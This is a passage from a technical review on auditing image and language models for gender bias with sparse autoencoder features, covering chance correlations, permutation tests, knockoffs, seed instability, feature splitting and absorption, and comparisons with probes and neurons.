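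*Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) derives the distribution of this maximum. For independent features without extreme values, the result implies a median of 0.13 and a 95th percentile of 0.15 in the same example. Combinations of features can reach much higher chance correlations than single features. In the paper's example, an algorithm searched 47,292 measurements of gene activity in 90 people and found 25 that together correlated at 0.92 with the activity of another gene. This is less remarkable than it sounds because, by the formula above, the best single measurement could reach about 0.51 by chance, and there are vastly more sets of 25 than single measurements. An auditor who fits a gender axis to selected features on 90 labelled photographs could likewise get a high correlation by chance.

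With a million photographs, a correlation of 0.01 is highly statistically significant but too weak to matter, so significance is little help in deciding which features belong on the list. Chance is a bigger concern with small labelled samples, case studies on a few hundred texts, and rare groups.

#### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that no correlation depends mainly on a few inputs. Fan and colleagues warn that the maximum is sensitive to extreme values, which are common in sparse features. For example, a set of 1,000 photographs might include ten of people over 80, and a feature might fire on only one photograph. If that photograph is one of the ten, the feature correlates at 0.31 with being over 80, more than twice the formula's limit. By chance, this would happen to about 1% of such features, or about five in an SAE with 500 of them.

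Dependence between features usually has the opposite effect. If an SAE has learned many near-copies of the same features, there are fewer independent chances for a lucky match, so the formula gives too high a value. Dependence between photographs is a worse problem because it makes the formula's value too low. If the 1,000 photographs are really four each of 250 people, with nearly identical scores and activations across each person's photographs, the largest chance correlation is about 0.29.

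#### A permutation test

An auditor can measure the chance level by shuffling the scores among the photographs, recomputing every feature's correlation, and recording the largest absolute value. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large the maximum gets when the scores are unrelated to the photographs. A feature passes if its real correlation, in absolute value, exceeds at least 950 of the 1,000 recorded values, which keeps the probability of passing even one feature by chance to about 5%. Shuffling the scores leaves the activations unchanged, so the test preserves their sparsity and the dependence between them. When the same people appear repeatedly, the auditor has to shuffle the scores between people and keep each person's photographs together.

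*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports a shuffle test on language-model features, using the difference in a feature's average activation between two sets of text as the test statistic. The largest real difference was 31.55. Across 200 shuffles of the labels, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached the real value. The feature with the largest real difference was only 15th in the study's main ranking, which used a standardised score. The top-ranked feature had a difference of 11.87, also far above chance. Standardised scores would have made a poor test statistic because they were larger for shuffled labels than for real ones.

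Passing this test shows only that a feature follows the scores. If the detector relies on hair length, a hair feature will pass easily.

The auditor should also measure the chosen features again on fresh photographs, because the top of any ranking includes features that scored well by chance on the first set. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) splits its 1,200 text sequences into separate sets for training the SAE, scoring features and testing them. Two early scoring methods failed. Ranking features by how often they fired picked out ones that were always on. Ranking them by selectivity returned twelve features whose main tokens appeared only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few to test.

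### Knockoffs

A permutation test guards against even one false entry, which is strict for an auditor who would happily read through 50 features if 45 were real. Knockoffs instead control the expected share of false entries. For each feature, the researcher generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link to the label beyond what the real features explain. A classifier then receives the originals and the copies together, and each feature gets the score

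$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on the original and $\tilde\beta_j$ its weight on the copy. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features with scores below $-t$ therefore estimates how many useless ones have scores above $t$. If 40 features score at least 0.2 and three score −0.2 or less, the estimated share of false discoveries is $(1+3)/40$, or 10%. (The extra 1 is a safety margin that the proof needs.) The researcher picks the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate within the target.

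Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to an SAE with 32,768 features on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. With a target of 10%, the method selected 129 of the 512 features it examined.

Those 512 were the most active features, under 2% of the dictionary. Enkhbayar had to shorten the list because the method requires more sentences than features, but shortening it could easily remove a rare but informative feature. The copies were drawn from a normal distribution, while SAE activations are never negative and often exactly zero. The 10% guarantee depends on modelling the distribution of activations correctly, so it is only approximate here. The experiment covers one small model and one labelled task.

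Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the examined features carry no signal about sentiment, but the results don't establish this. The method tests whether a feature adds anything once the classifier has all the others, so it can exclude both of two near-identical sentiment features. With pseudo-labels, it can also exclude the feature the auditor wants. If a detector assigns gender labels entirely by hair, a perfect gender feature adds nothing to a hair feature in predicting those labels. Knockoffs would tend to keep the hair feature and exclude the gender feature, and their guarantee would still hold.

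### Training the SAE again

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed. They paired the features of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of the 32,768 features qualified. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

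Even among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched features had clear descriptions, so an auditor can't tell from a feature's description whether it would reappear after retraining. SAEs shared more features when they had smaller dictionaries, were trained for longer or used an older design that penalises total activation.

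*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features on GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Their dictionary was smaller and their test compared only decoder directions, which probably explains some of the difference. Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable ones fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing four times as many of them damaged the reconstruction less. They also responded more often to surface patterns such as word fragments.

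Gender is common in text and photographs, so its main features are probably stable across retraining. A feature for a small religious group is less likely to be stable.

Even the unstable features weren't random, since together they covered much the same region of the model's activity in every run, but each SAE divided that region differently. This matters less for an auditor who projects out a set of features, which depends only on the region they span, than for one who wants to report that "feature 9,041 is the gender feature". The obvious check is to train a few SAEs with different seeds, rank the features in each, and see whether the top ones match.

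Published SAEs don't always let us check whether a feature would survive retraining. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma-2 models, started from the same seed. Agreement between those SAEs is therefore weak evidence that a feature would survive.

#### How much data the SAE needs

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using the same strict definition of a shared feature. These are the results for two SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B:

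| Training tokens | Shared features, BatchTopK | Shared features, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show that the features are reproducible. The overlap may also overstate reproducibility. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show as examples, the feature has the same number in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights. Different seeds would probably have produced less overlap.

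CLIP produces one vector per photograph, so an auditor who trains an SAE on a million photographs has only a fifth of the smallest amount of training data in the table. Image models may need less data than language models, but the auditor shouldn't assume so without retraining.

### Splitting and absorption

Some differences between SAEs are systematic, such as feature splitting, where a larger SAE replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. A small SAE might have a single feature for women, while a larger one has separate features for elderly women, women in sports kit and women in business dress.

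Splitting gender across several features pushes it down the ranking. In a balanced sample, a feature that fires on every woman and no man has a correlation of 1.00 with gender. If ten features each fire on a different tenth of the women and on no men, each has a correlation of only 0.23. A feature for long hair, which had a correlation of 0.70 with true gender in the earlier example, would then appear above all ten in the auditor's ranking, even if the labels and the ranking rule were faultless.

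Absorption is harder to spot. Paulo and Belrose describe the standard example, in which a feature for "starts with L" fails to fire on "lion" because a specific feature for that word fires instead. For gender, suppose an SAE has a general feature for women and a specific one for brides. The bride feature's decoder direction can include the direction for "woman", which lets the SAE represent a bride with one active feature instead of two. Because training favours fewer active features, the general feature stops firing on brides.

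If a fifth of the women in the sample are brides, the general feature still correlates at 0.82 with gender and stays near the top of the ranking, while the bride feature correlates at 0.33 and may fall below the cut-off. An auditor who switches off only the general feature leaves the gender information in place for every bride. The general feature would fail DeBiasLens's 90% rule, because it fires on only 80% of women.

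More training data doesn't reliably help. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than the 500-million-token reference.

### Tests with known answers

The true features of CLIP and Gemma are unknown, so nobody can say how many an SAE missed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoid this problem by generating artificial data from features they define. Their standard version has 16,384 true features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. To make one data point, the program selects which features fire, scales each one's direction by a random strength, and adds the results.

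The firing pattern imitates some properties of real data. A few features are common and most are rare, and some pairs tend to fire together. Many features belong to a hierarchy, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can fire only if "dog" does, and can't fire alongside its siblings.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 4,096 features on 200 million data points and treated each SAE feature as a detector for the true feature it matched best. They measured F1, which combines the share of a detector's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The best SAE design reached about 0.88, while linear probes trained on true labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. Every true feature in the data is a straight direction, exactly as SAEs assume, so the gap comes from the SAEs and their training. A concern for anyone looking for gender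 features is that SAEs rebuilt the data better but matched the true features slightly less well when those features were more strongly correlated. This fits earlier findings that SAEs merge correlated features.

An auditor could add a simulated detector to the benchmark, which has none. The auditor would name one common true feature "woman" and another "long hair", and make them fire together as often as women and long hair appear together in photographs. The detector would output the value of "woman" for most data points and the value of "long hair" for the rest, a random share $p$. After training an SAE as usual, the auditor would rank its features once by the detector's output and once by the true "woman" feature, and compare the two rankings.

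At $p=0$ the detector is perfect, so any failure must come from the SAE or the ranking rule. Raising $p$ would show when the hair feature starts to rank above the gender feature, and whether Stylist or DIAL's average difference still ranks the gender feature higher at values of $p$ where correlation no longer does. Adding "bride" below "woman" in the hierarchy would also test absorption. The experiment couldn't show how much real detectors rely on hair, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows which settings resemble a real model.

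### Probes, raw coordinates and neurons

An auditor may not need an SAE to recognise an attribute. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on SAE features with ordinary classifiers trained directly on a language model's activity, using 113 datasets, including one about the gender of historical figures. For each dataset, they trained the SAE probes on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. DIAL uses the same difference in average activation.

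To imitate a sensible user, researchers picked whichever method did best on validation data and then measured it on test data. Adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average result and made no meaningful difference when examples were few or classes were unbalanced. In a direct comparison on randomly flipped labels, SAE probes did no better than ordinary ones. Training on flipped labels resembles training on the output of a detector that makes random errors, so SAE features offer no obvious protection against that kind of noise.

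Features also failed to carry over to new data. One identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. Gender features found in English text could fail the same way in other languages.

Some top-ranked features were unrelated to the task. The best one for recognising headlines from the Obama presidency fired on strings of numbers and had an AUC of 0.78. The best one for separating human from AI-written text fired on punctuation, which worked because the AI texts in that dataset ended with a full stop more often. Both features were ranked using true labels, so even with true labels a feature can rank first because of a quirk of the dataset.

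One result favours single features. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one SAE feature classified the mislabelled sentences much more accurately than an ordinary probe did. A single feature has little capacity to fit labelling errors. But its overall accuracy was about the same as the probe's, so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues call their study one data point and don't reject SAEs as a whole.

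An even simpler baseline uses single numbers from the model's own vectors, with no SAE and no probe. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, expressed the last internal vector of three small language models along the directions that the output layer uses. For each class, they then chose the coordinate and the SAE feature that best identified it on 600 labelled texts. On 1,200 other texts, the coordinate had a higher AUC than the SAE feature in all 18 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.18.

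The 18 comparisons cover nine combinations of model and task, each with two SAE settings, so they aren't independent. The SAEs were small, with 1,024 features each, and were trained on only 2,400 texts. The tasks were emotion, news topic and film reviews. A large SAE might do better on gender. Still, anyone who claims that an SAE has isolated gender should first check whether a raw coordinate isolates it equally well.

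SAE features don't always separate concepts better than individual neurons do, although the usual argument against reading neurons is that each one mixes unrelated concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 test on GPT-2 in which SAE features were worse than neurons at disentangling geographic data.

If this holds more widely, an auditor could apply the same ranking rules to the model's own neurons, without having to train an SAE or account for the effect of its random seed. Hu and colleagues already found neurons for race in this way. For editing, however, Shi and colleagues got better results with SAE features, because changing ordinary neurons damaged the generated faces.

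### Finding what nobody was looking for

Defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons test the wrong use. *Position* (2025) accepts that SAEs may be worse for acting on a concept the user can already name, but argues that their strength is finding concepts the user didn't know to look for. Its examples include fairness audits, where an SAE might reveal an unexpected concept that biases a model's output.

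Wu and Walmsley (2025), in *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, compared SAE features from two image models with volunteers' labels for galaxy shapes. For one model, the 64 most active features had an average best correlation of 0.30 with the labels, compared with 0.04 for random features and 0.18 for 64 principal components. Principal component analysis did better than the SAE when each used only its top five components or features. The SAE also produced features outside the volunteers' categories, such as dust lanes in galaxies seen from the side.

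Ranking features by a gender score falls between the two uses. Gender is a known concept, so an ordinary probe is probably the better tool for recognising it, and the auditor can train one on the same pseudo-labels. But a probe gives a single direction that may mix hair, clothing and faces, which a list of features can show separately. Ahsan and Wallace learned from the passages that activated a single feature that Gemma-2 linked Black patients with prison and cocaine, which an accuracy figure for race would not have revealed.

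A probe can also be partly interpreted. Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, looked at where it scored highest, and found the same punctuation problem that the SAE had exposed. They acknowledge that an SAE can separate several independent cues where a probe finds only the strongest, and that public libraries of described features make the SAE more convenient. To compare the two fairly, researchers could plant an unexpected cue in a classifier's training data, give some auditors the top SAE features and others the texts on which a probe scores highest, and count how many in each group find the cue.
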